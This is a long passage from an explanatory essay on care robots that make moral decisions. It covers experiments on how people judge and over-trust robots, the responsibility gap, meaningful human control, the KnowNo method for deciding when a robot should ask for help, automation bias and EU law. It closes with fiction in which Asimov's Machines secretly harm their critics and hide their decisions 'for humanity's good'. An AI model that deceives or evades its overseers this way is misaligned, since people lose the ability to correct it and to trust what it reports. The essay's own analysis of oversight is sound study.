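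Poulsen and colleagues, a group of machine ethicists and commentators, replied with no single shared defence. Adam Poulsen does not think moral machines are inevitable, but he expects healthcare to need them because carers are scarce. A robot that cannot take account of a patient's values may not recognise, for instance, that she needs company. He argues that residents would be better off with a therapy dog that could understand their values and act on them. He would not give the same ability to a surgical robot, because an ethical decision that interrupted an operation could injure the patient.

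Susan and Michael Anderson say that van Wynsberghe and Robbins misunderstood the claim about inevitability. The Andersons think the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because companies are already developing machines that act by themselves in ways that affect people. Their ethical machine would make ethical decisions and act on them, but could not be morally responsible as a human is. They consider this an advantage, since they don't want a machine that is free to act unethically. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, adds that some decisions come too fast for a person. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, may not be alert enough to take over in time.

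The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies that the task itself determines whether an autonomous machine will have a moral role, so nobody decides this separately. A machine needs no moral agency for a task that people can do without it. But if people need moral agency to do a task, handing it to a machine that works without supervision hands over the moral role as well. Releasing pills at 8:00 would not require moral agency, but responding to an owner who refuses them would.

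Fossa's argument does not show that anyone should hand the second task to a robot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can accept the argument and still conclude that a person should keep the task, or they can divide it, as the wee-bot does, so that the robot reports the refusal and a nurse responds. Dividing the task works well when a nurse can answer. If the owner refuses her pills at three in the morning and nobody picks up the phone, the robot has to press her to take them, wait, or call an ambulance. Whoever programs it must either give it a way to weigh these options or fix the answer in advance.

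## How do people judge robots that decide, and do they trust them too much?

When a robot's owner refuses her pills at three in the morning, her family and the day staff will later judge whatever the robot does. Psychologists study such judgements with short invented stories. They change one detail, such as whether the nurse is a person or a robot, and give each version to a different group of readers. If the groups rate the decision differently, the changed detail is probably the reason. But people's opinions of a robot in a story are a poor guide to how they act when a real one gives them advice, so other researchers have staged encounters with robots and watched how people responded.

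### Nurses who medicate a patient by force

*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, uses a story very close to the case of the refused pills. In the story, set in 2035, a patient refuses a medicine, and the doctor in charge of the ward has told the nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse, either a woman called Lena or a robot called Lena-Med, has reason to think the medicine would help but is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either medicates the patient by force or respects the refusal.

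The researchers first read the version with the forceful robot to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Most reacted with fear or dislike. Many focused so much on the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought she would be worse, because she would know what she was doing. Many thought she would be better, because the patient could ask her for reasons and she could ask the doctor what the order meant. An 85-year-old man said he would trust another person more because that person was "a mammal like me".

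Four experiments followed. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, such as that it was morally right or inhumane. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a public library in Espoo, the robot that used force scored 0.97 points lower than the human nurse who did the same. When the nurse respected the refusal, the robot and the human scored about the same.

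People may judge the forceful robot more harshly because they assume robots are bad at nursing. An online experiment with 981 participants tested this by adding to the story that colleagues either praised the nurse or complained of constant mistakes. The forceful robot still scored lower than the forceful human, by 0.58 points when both were competent and 0.68 when both were not. People may also expect a robot's use of force to end badly. For 267 library visitors in Helsinki, the story continued to the next day, when the patient was either unchanged or dead from a sudden illness. The gap was 0.56 points if the patient lived and 0.70 if the patient died. The gap also persisted among 500 online participants when an AI doctor, rather than a human one, gave the order.

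In the competence experiment, participants thought a competent human nurse should refuse to use force, but they slightly preferred that an incompetent one obey the doctor. They seem to have wanted the incompetent nurse to leave the decision to someone more capable. Their preference did not reverse in this way when the robot's record changed. People apparently give a human nurse more discretion as she shows she is competent, and it is unclear whether a robot can earn discretion in the same way.

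Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these experiments. The nurse could respect the patient only by disobeying the doctor, so participants may have approved of the robot's concern for the patient, its willingness to question an order, or both. The medicine was also not essential, so the results may not apply to a heart drug that is dangerous to miss.

Force is an extreme response, and psychologists in Lisbon removed it from the story when they tested 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal. In their version, a human or robot nurse explained why the medicine mattered, then either accepted the patient's refusal or told her that she would have to take it. Participants again approved more of the nurse who accepted the refusal, but this time they judged the human and the robot alike. Perhaps people mainly object to a machine physically forcing someone who has refused. Participants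 also rated the insistent nurse as slightly more competent and trustworthy than the one who gave way, so a care robot that insists might lose moral approval but gain trust.

### Robots that must sacrifice someone

Most research on how people judge robots' moral decisions concerns life and death. In a trolley problem, a runaway vehicle is about to kill several people, and someone can save them only by diverting it towards one other person. In 2015, Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked people what a robot should do in this situation. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save four.

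Blame followed the same pattern. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found in three further studies that people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, while the reverse was true for a human. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz ran two experiments comparing Japanese and American participants and found similar judgements in both groups, so the pattern is not limited to one country.

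*Why people judge humans differently from machines* also describes more than 80 experiments by other researchers, which led to the broader claim that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If that is right, people would give a human carer who brings the wrong pill more credit for meaning well than they would give a robot that made the same mistake.

The nursing experiments fit this claim only partly. The patient's death lowered the robot's and the human's scores by similar amounts, whereas it should have lowered the robot's more if outcomes mattered more for robots. People were also less willing to let a robot than a human force a helpful medicine on a patient, though they might have been more willing if they wanted robots to maximise good results. But an important difference between the dilemmas is that the trolley problem sets one stranger's life against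 the lives of others, while in the nursing story the person who would benefit is the one who refuses. Most people think she has a special claim to decide.

Even in rescues, people sometimes prefer a robot to save fewer people. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which an agent had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent person. The pattern reappeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. The agent had to rescue someone in these stories, which may matter, because in a trolley problem a robot that saves fewer people by doing nothing also looks as if it has failed to do its job.

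*AI in the Sky* suggests another reason for the difference in blame. Participants considered a military strike that would prevent an attack but put a child at risk. More than 80% thought the missile should be launched, whether a human drone pilot or an artificial agent made the decision. They therefore held humans and machines to the same norm, but still blamed them differently. A pilot who cancels a strike breaks a chain of command, and people count that against him. They see a machine as less a part of that chain, so its disobedience seems less serious, but its orders also excuse it less. Laakasuo and colleagues add that the difference shrank when the decision-makers had permission to decide for themselves.

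When a nurse holds a patient down on a doctor's instructions, people may partly excuse her because she is in a difficult position between the doctor and the patient. A robot in the same position apparently gets less sympathy.

Not every experiment finds that people judge humans and machines differently. *Who’s to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, used stories about driving, medicine and war in which an agent either kept to a norm or broke it. Participants blamed agents more for breaking the norm, and they blamed human and machine offenders equally. The choice of stories may explain why the experiments disagree. When one action plainly breaks a norm, people can blame anyone who does it. In a trolley problem or a refusal of medicine, each option breaks some norm, so people's expectations of robots have more room to affect their judgement.

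### Aversion to machines that decide

People can approve of what a robot did and still think it should not have been allowed to decide. Laakasuo and colleagues compare the robot with a child. Most of us would not let a child make a serious moral decision, but we would probably judge a child leniently if someone forced them to make one and it went wrong.

In nine studies, published in 2018 as *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants preferred humans to make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military. They did so even when a machine's decision turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel.

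Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion by limiting the machine to advising a person, describing it as more expert, and describing it as more capable of feeling. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove. The last change is the most doubtful. In their account of the work, Laakasuo and colleagues report that making a medical computer seem more like a mind apparently made it less acceptable as a moral decision-maker. Makers who give a care robot a sympathetic face and voice should not assume that families will trust it with decisions about medicine.

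Limiting the robot to advice, which looks like the easiest remedy, works only if the owner can hear the advice and still make up her own mind. The robot would tell her that she ought to take her pills, for example, and she would decide.

### Two robots against one person

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong if everyone else in the room gives it. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with robots in place of the other people. Their results conflict on whether adults go along with the robots, but children seem to conform more readily.

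Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, tried a version about values. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat between two Furhat robots, humanoid heads with projected faces. In each of 21 rounds, the participant saw a set of pictures illustrating a value and chose which of two words described the pictures better. The team had used an earlier survey to choose sets that both words fitted about equally well. The robots then announced their own choices, and the participant could keep or change the first answer.

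The researchers also gave the two robots different characters. When they described pictures, one robot linked them to human life, saying of a mother and daughter that it was wonderful to have someone taking care of you. The other said it liked the pastel colours. Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the first robot as more aware of values.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Answers changed |
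|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0% |
| Only the robot less aware of values | 1.02% |
| Only the robot more aware of values | 2.83% |
| Both robots | 22.73% |

Pusceddu and colleagues expected people to rely more on the robot that seemed aware of values, but they did not. The difference between the second and third rows is small, at one changed answer versus three. Participants did rate that robot as more loyal, and looked at it somewhat more while it described a picture. When both robots disagreed with them, participants took longer to settle on a final answer.

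The last row is based on only about 66 trials, in which people who worked in the same building as the experimenters changed 15 answers. Nobody tested a group of humans for comparison. It would also be unfair to call the changes over-trust, because neither word was wrong and a participant may have seen the point of the other word, as they might with a friend.

The finding that two robots were so much more persuasive than one still matters for care homes. A resident may hear the same advice from the robot by her bed and the speaker in her room and take it for two opinions, although one company's model produced both. Someone could use this to manipulate her. Pusceddu and colleagues also see a benefit, because a robot that makes people hesitate could stop them from answering a fraudulent message.

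### The robot in the smoke

The best-known evidence of over-trust comes from a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which Paul Robinette and colleagues described in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a meeting room. It took half of them the wrong way first. Once the participant was inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, and a fire alarm went off.

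Each participant came out to find the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The safe and obvious choice was to leave the way they had come in, but all 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail a few minutes before.

The researchers then made the robot behave worse in a few smaller trials. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Most participants still did not leave by the door they had entered through.

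Some of this trust may have been trust in the university. People who volunteer for an experiment reasonably assume that nobody will let them get hurt, and the label on the robot suggested that someone competent had put it there for this purpose. People might be more or less careful in a real fire. But residents of a care home have similar reasons to defer to a robot, since they assume the home would not have bought a dangerous one. The most troubling result is that the robot's earlier failure made no visible difference, because engineers sometimes hope that users will learn from a robot's mistakes how far to rely on it.

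### Why people follow robots they say they distrust

The same people may well object to machines making moral decisions and still follow a failing robot through smoke. A reader of a story about Lena-Med is judging whether a machine should decide, with time to think, no stake in the outcome and a human nurse as the obvious alternative. Someone in a smoky corridor has to decide what to do at once, with only the robot's suggestion to go on.

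Objecting to a robot also takes more effort than going along with it. Suppose a robot's owner tells a pollster that no robot should decide whether she takes her medicine. At eight the next morning, her robot reminds her to take it. At 8:15 it explains the danger of skipping a dose, and at 8:30 it asks again. She takes the pills so that she can eat breakfast undisturbed. The robot logs this as a success, even though she still thinks the decision should not be the robot's.

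People may also deny a robot the right to decide while believing that it knows more than they do. The owner may resent the robot's tone but still assume it is right about the pills, because she thinks it has read her medical notes, remembers every dose and has no reason to lie. Similarly, the Lisbon participants approved less of the insistent nurse but thought it more competent.

Trusting robots too much weakens the plan to give them only an advisory role. If an owner nearly always follows a robot's advice, the robot's designer makes most of the owner's decisions, just as whoever sets the alert threshold on a night monitor decides when it sounds an alert. Staff who supervise a robot can defer to it in the same way.

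### What opinion surveys ask

Surveys reach far more people than experiments, but their results depend heavily on the question. A 2012 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission asked nearly 27,000 people which areas robots should be banned from. Sixty per cent chose the care of children, elderly and disabled people, 34% chose education and 27% chose healthcare. When the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 Americans in 2017 whether they would want a robot caregiver for themselves or a family member, 41% said yes and 59% said no. Nearly half said they would feel better about a robot caregiver if a human operator could monitor it at all times.

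The results of a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025 seem much more favourable. More than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, although 84% thought that workplace AI needed careful management to protect privacy and keep decisions transparent. The survey was about workplaces, so it does not show that Europeans have become more favourable to care robots. Someone can welcome robots in a warehouse but not want one to care for her mother. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel compared Eurobarometer surveys from 2012 to 2017 in *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019) and found that attitudes had become less favourable, most sharply towards robots at work.

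General questions also leave out details that can change people's opinions. Someone asked about a "robot caregiver" may picture a machine that fetches water or one that holds people down. In Robohub's poll about the patient who ordered a drink, opinion shifted a good deal depending on who owned the robot.

Pusceddu and colleagues mention focus groups in which most people were not worried that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their own values, because they had never considered the possibility. A survey of those people would have recorded their lack of worry as confidence.

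### What acceptance is evidence of

Acceptance matters because care is done to people, and a decision is usually worse simply because its recipient hates it. If residents are afraid of a robot that gives injections, the robot harms them by frightening them, even if it chooses the right drug. Their reasons for objecting can also help engineers. The Finnish residents wanted a nurse they could question and who could question the doctor, so a maker could give the robot a quick way to connect a resident to the person who gave the order.

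But approval is a poor measure of whether a decision was right. In the experiment where the patient died of a sudden illness, participants gave the decisions lower scores even though the story did not say that the nurse had caused the death. A robot's reputation in a care home could likewise depend on events it did not control. People may also object more to less serious faults. Pusceddu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the humanoid robot iCub in which participants objected more to breaches of social norms than to breaches of privacy, so a polite robot that reported everything to a resident's family might still do well in a satisfaction survey.

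People may also accept a robot because they are resigned to it. The residents in Finland who needed the most care objected slightly less to the forceful robot, and supposed that they "would get used to anything". They had already lost much of their control over daily life. If a home surveyed its residents after a year with such a robot, few complaints would not show whether the robot was treating them well.

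People's disapproval of a robot's decision proves no more about whether it was right than their approval does. Participants rated the robot lower than a human nurse for using force in exactly the same way, though the patient in the story had the same reason to complain about either. If using force was wrong, participants rated the human nurse too highly.

To find out whether residents trust a robot the right amount, a care home would have to know when the robot was right. It could compare how often residents followed good and bad advice in cases where a mistake would do no harm, such as a wrong time for lunch. If they followed both equally often, the robot's influence would not depend on whether its advice was good, and frequent compliance would be a reason to watch the robot more closely.

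## Who answers for a robot's decision, and which decisions must stay with people?

Suppose a care robot reminds its owner each morning to take her heart pills. Over several months, it learns that she snaps at it before breakfast but usually takes the pills if it waits until she is in a better mood. One day her mood stays low, the robot keeps waiting, and by evening she has had a stroke that the pills would probably have prevented. The nurse who remotely supervises this robot and forty others saw no alert, because the robot sends one only when an owner refuses, and it had not yet reminded the owner that day.

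### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. One of his examples is a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power, and then runs into a small child.

On his account, we can hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so a user who follows it takes over control and responsibility from the maker. Someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. But no manual can list what a robot will do after months of learning in somebody's home.

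Everyone involved in the accident with the heart pills therefore has a defence.

| Party | Contribution to the accident | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Sold a robot that learns when to give reminders | The method works for most owners, and nobody could predict what it would learn in this flat |
| Care provider | Relied on the robot for a drug that is dangerous to miss | The manual recommended the robot for reminders |
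| Supervising nurse | Did not check on the owner all day | She had 41 robots to watch and received no alert |
| Owner | Snapped at the robot in the mornings | She never told it to stop, and did not know it was learning from her moods |

Matthias thought that better engineering would not remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He did not think a person could check every decision, since people often use these machines precisely where no expert is available. He also thought society would not give up such machines. He noted that victims can still be compensated when nobody is at fault, because taxes and insurance can spread the cost.

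His argument applies best to robots that keep learning after delivery. A maker that trains the model beforehand and changes it only through updates can test each version before release, and can hardly attribute what the robot has learned to conditions in the owner's flat. The maker may still be unable to predict what the model will do in an unusual case.

### Whether existing duties are enough

An obvious reply is that the maker did not need to predict this particular delay to be responsible. Anyone who builds a robot that learns when to give reminders can foresee that it might learn to give them too late, and a two-hour limit would have prevented the accident. In much the same way, the law holds a drunk driver responsible even if he could not brake in time, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. The provider also made an earlier choice when it put the robot in charge of a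 dangerous drug without asking how long the robot might wait.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses a military version of this reply. Its proponent argues that commanders who follow NATO's existing targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that commanders who use it elsewhere are to blame. A care provider has comparable procedures, such as assessing the resident, writing a care plan and reviewing it.

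Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a procedure can give someone a duty she cannot carry out. Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander would have to consider its range and accuracy, how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could take control of it, how well its operators are trained and whether anyone could switch it off in time. They doubt that commanders could assess all this just because the rules required it. People who depend on computers for decisions may also feel less responsible for the results. Similarly, a care manager can sign a form accepting responsibility for 41 robots with no way to find out what they have learned.

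We can probably use existing duties to identify someone to blame for most accidents of this kind, but they are less useful for ensuring that somebody could have prevented the accident.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats who wanted limits on autonomous weapons introduced the phrase *meaningful human control*, but did not define it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control and argue that both also apply outside war.

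Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons and the facts that matter. They illustrate a failure with software that had learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It classified its pictures well, but only by detecting snow, because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The reminder robot failed in a similar way. The nurse wanted the owner to take the pills because of her heart, but the robot's timing depended on the owner's mood, and its behaviour didn't change as the danger of waiting grew during the day.

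The reasons a system tracks may belong to a designer or lawmaker instead of the person at the controls, and they may be bad. If a robot presses residents to take their medicine because its provider profits from it, the robot is still tracking the provider's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they think control is necessary, but not sufficient, for a system to be morally good.

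Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. The condition is not met if different people each understand only one part. The maker's engineers may have known that the robot could learn long delays, but assumed that the staff would watch for them. The nurse knew that she was responsible for the owner, but thought the robot reminded everyone by nine. Even if all of them were competent and conscientious, there would still be a gap in responsibility.

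To close it, the provider could train the nurse, and the maker could show her how long each robot now waits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a supervisor to a pilot, who has a duty to check before take-off that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. The designers have a duty to make that check possible. Changing the surroundings can also help. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists is easier to control in a separate lane, and a robot that cannot judge a delay is easier to control if it handles only vitamins.

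The two conditions do not specify whose reasons a robot should track when, say, an owner and her doctor disagree, or how a robot should recognise when to stop and ask.

### How a robot can decide when to ask

A robot could ask whenever its language model reports that it is unsure, but such models often give wrong answers with great confidence. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to correct for this. It uses the model's record on earlier cases to work out which options the robot cannot yet rule out. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

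1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software records the probability it gives to each.
3. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person, who picks one or stops the task.

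The threshold comes from *calibration*, in which people mark the right option in a set of earlier cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are nine such cases and the model gave the right option these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

Each case gets a score of 1 minus its probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. For *N* cases and an acceptable error rate ε, the method lists the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in this position, rounded up:

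(N + 1) × (1 − ε)

With nine cases and an error rate of 20%, the robot takes the eighth score (10 × 0.8), which is 0.70. It then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30 (1 − 0.70). For an error rate of 10%, it takes the ninth score, and the threshold falls to 0.10.

Now suppose that the owner asks for "my pills", and she has one box for the morning and another for the evening.

| When she asks | Morning box | Evening box | Other three options together | 80% target | 90% target |
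|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 8:00, with the evening box empty | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Brings morning box | Brings morning box |
| At 10:00 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Brings morning box | Asks which box |
| At 15:00 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.14, none above 0.06 | Asks which box | Asks which box |

The calculation works because, if the new case comes from the same mix of situations as the nine old ones, the probability assigned to its right option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a combined ranking. With the threshold at 0.30, the robot discards the right option only if it comes in one of the bottom two places. It therefore keeps the right option at least 80% of the time. It also succeeds at least that often if the person it asks answers correctly and it can carry out the chosen step.

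This does not require the model's own confidence to be accurate. With a worse model, the threshold is lower and the robot asks for help more often. In one test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose the right plan in about 87% of cases with either of two models, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases, which took up to four hours to label. A robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of the trials. A robot that needs help with nearly every task would do less damage than one that guessed, though it would save a busy care home little time.

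A target of 80% or 90% would be far too low for medicine. A target of 99% needs at least 99 calibration cases, because with fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list and the robot has to keep every option. The method also counts every mistake equally, so bringing the wrong juice counts as much as bringing a double dose. The promised rate is an average, so a robot could meet it overall and still fail most of the time with one resident whose speech it can't interpret reliably.

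Later systems deal with some of the other weaknesses. KnowNo assumes that the robot can physically carry out whatever it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot predicts the results of several possible movements, describes them in words, and has a vision-language model choose between them or answer "none of the above". If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to train the planner itself so that it needs help at fewer steps. Long tasks remain difficult because each action affects the next situation, so the robot may end up in situations unlike those it was calibrated on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the method's statistical assumption is less plausible in such tasks.

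### When there is no agreed right answer

Calibration requires someone to mark the right answer, which is easy when the owner knows which box she meant but much harder when she refuses her pills. Suppose six of ten nurses would ring the pharmacist and four would wait. If the calibration set records only the majority's answer, the robot's threshold depends only on how well it predicts what the six would do. A benchmark that records only the majority's answer has the same fault.

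Ren and colleagues have a version for cases with several acceptable answers, such as when a person wants a soft drink and either of two brands will do. It would help if all ten nurses found both responses acceptable. But some of the four may think it wrong to discuss the owner's medicine with a pharmacist before she agrees.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the effect of ignoring such disagreement, using photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. They first calibrated on the experts' combined verdict, aiming to include the right diagnosis 72% of the time. Measured against the experts' actual opinions, the results fell short by 10% on average. They corrected this by calibrating on answers drawn at random in proportion to those opinions. For the ten nurses, the calibration would use "ring the pharmacist"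 about six times out of ten and "wait" about four.

The correction makes the robot more likely to keep both options and ask. But while a skin patient has a particular condition that doctors could sometimes identify with an invasive test, no test would show which nurses are right about the refusal. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work that makes a related point, that a common measure of calibration is ill-defined when the people labelling the cases genuinely disagree. At best, the robot can guarantee that its list usually includes what a nurse from that group would do. If nobody asked any owners, the list may leave out what most owners would want.

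A robot can therefore face a serious value conflict and show no sign of uncertainty. If nearly all the nurses in the calibration set would urge her to take the pills, that may be the only option left, and the robot will do it without asking anyone. For decisions like this, it would be safer to list in advance the situations in which the robot must ask a person, however confident its model is.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

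Asking a person helps only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one. In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They tend to defer to the software, and when they do overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Green also argued that oversight rules can do harm, because they make a faulty system seem safe and let its maker or owner blame the person who was supposed to watch it. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it uses the system.

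His review concerned government software, but medical experiments have had similar results. In a 2023 study, the German radiologist Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, they classified about 46% correctly, and inexperienced radiologists only 20%. Experience helped, but even the experts made many errors that they would probably have avoided working alone. Unlike the people who followed a failing robot through smoke, they were not in an emergency.

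Other evidence is more encouraging. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where software gave each call a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those. The staff did not depend on the score alone, because they could hear the caller and look up the family's records. A nurse who can talk to the owner also has independent information, which she would lack if she saw only the robot's summary.

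She also needs time. If each of her 41 robots asks ten questions in a twelve-hour shift, she gets one about every 105 seconds. At that rate, she will probably start approving whatever comes first on the list. A provider could check for this by sometimes sending her a plainly wrong proposal that the robot will not carry out, as airports insert pictures of weapons into luggage scans to test their staff. If she approves most of these, she isn't really overseeing the robots.

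### The law in December 2026

European Union law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but the main duties do not apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It also requires measures to keep overseers aware that they may rely on the system too much. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

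These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

The same regulation also took machinery, which includes most robots, largely out of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reports that the European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Some robots may still come under Article 14 for other reasons, such as being medical devices or inferring people's emotions from their faces. For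 many care robots, though, the duty of oversight will depend on the machinery rules.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires a machine that can change its own behaviour to stay within its defined task and space, and to let people correct it at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why. A message such as "I am waiting because she is upset" might have alerted the nurse. But the regulation is mainly about physical dangers such as crushing and collision, and it is doubtful whether a late reminder counts as one.

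Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter limits where health data are involved. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene. A nominal human decision-maker may not be enough to avoid the article. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a robot's proposals if a nurse approves all of them. It is less clear whether postponing a reminder affects the owner significantly enough for the article to apply, since most postponed reminders do no harm.

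Product liability comes closest to answering Matthias. A new EU directive, which explicitly treats software as a product, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, the owner would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone had been careless. When deciding whether the robot was defective, a court must consider the effect of its ability to learn after sale. If the case is too technically complex for her to prove, the court can presume part of it. Some of the gap remains, because the maker can still generally escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect.

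Technical standards add detail, though they are usually voluntary. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, covers hazards from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions as well as from its batteries and movements. Under the British standard BS 8611, designers should look for ethical hazards, such as deception and over-reliance, just as they look for physical hazards such as sharp edges. IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency that makers can test, including how well a system can explain its behaviour to users. None of the three specifies when a robot should accept its owner's refusal to take her pills.

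### Decisions that only a person may take

Some laws reserve a decision for a qualified person, which avoids the difficulty of judging oversight. Illinois did this for psychotherapy in August 2025. Its licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A companion robot could presumably still chat with a lonely resident, but nobody could offer its conversation as treatment for her depression.

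California's rule for health insurers is narrower. Since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or another suitably qualified professional may make that decision. The law lets software help with the work and approve requests, which makes sense because a wrong refusal usually harms the patient more than a wrong approval.

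Neither law was written for care robots, but California's approach could be adapted to them. A robot could fetch what its owner asks for and accept most refusals by itself, while a person would have to approve anything that goes against her wishes, such as withholding a drink or reporting her to her family. The rule would need exceptions for emergencies and for calls she had agreed to in advance. Because California's rule covers delay as well as denial, a version for care robots would also apply to the reminder robot. That robot could wait until after breakfast, but once the wait became dangerous, it would have to ask the owner or call the nurse.

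## How have fiction and public debate treated the question?

Writers were inventing machines that made decisions for people long before any law required people to oversee robots. Most people have seen far more robots in films than at home. A story can show what a choice involves, but not what a real robot would do, because the author controls both the choice and its consequences.

### From R.U.R. to Klara and the Sun

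Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened at Prague's National Theatre in 1921, introduced the word "robot". His robots are living creatures made in a factory, strong and intelligent but without souls, as the law professor Simon Chesterman explains on the Cambridge Blog. People use them first for work and then for war, and the robots eventually kill all their makers except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands, as they do.

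Humans make the most important decisions in Čapek's play. The company sells robots to governments as soldiers, and one of its scientists secretly changes the robots' character because the director's wife asks him to. Čapek saw how much could depend on the makers' motives, and on an alteration nobody else had checked. But until the last scene, when two robots each offer to die in place of the other, his robots obey and then kill without ever having to weigh one good against another.

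Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is closer to the case of the refused pills. Four giant computers, the Machines, run the world's economy. Small errors in their results turn out to be deliberate, and damage the careers of people who want to abolish them. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they do a little harm to a few people and conceal it, because the truth would also hurt. This is like hiding the tablet in the soup, but it affects the whole world. Asimov shows how a machine that puts preventing harm first can end up hiding its decisions from the people it protects. But the Machines' forecasts are correct, so no character has to deal with a well-meant deception that was a mistake.

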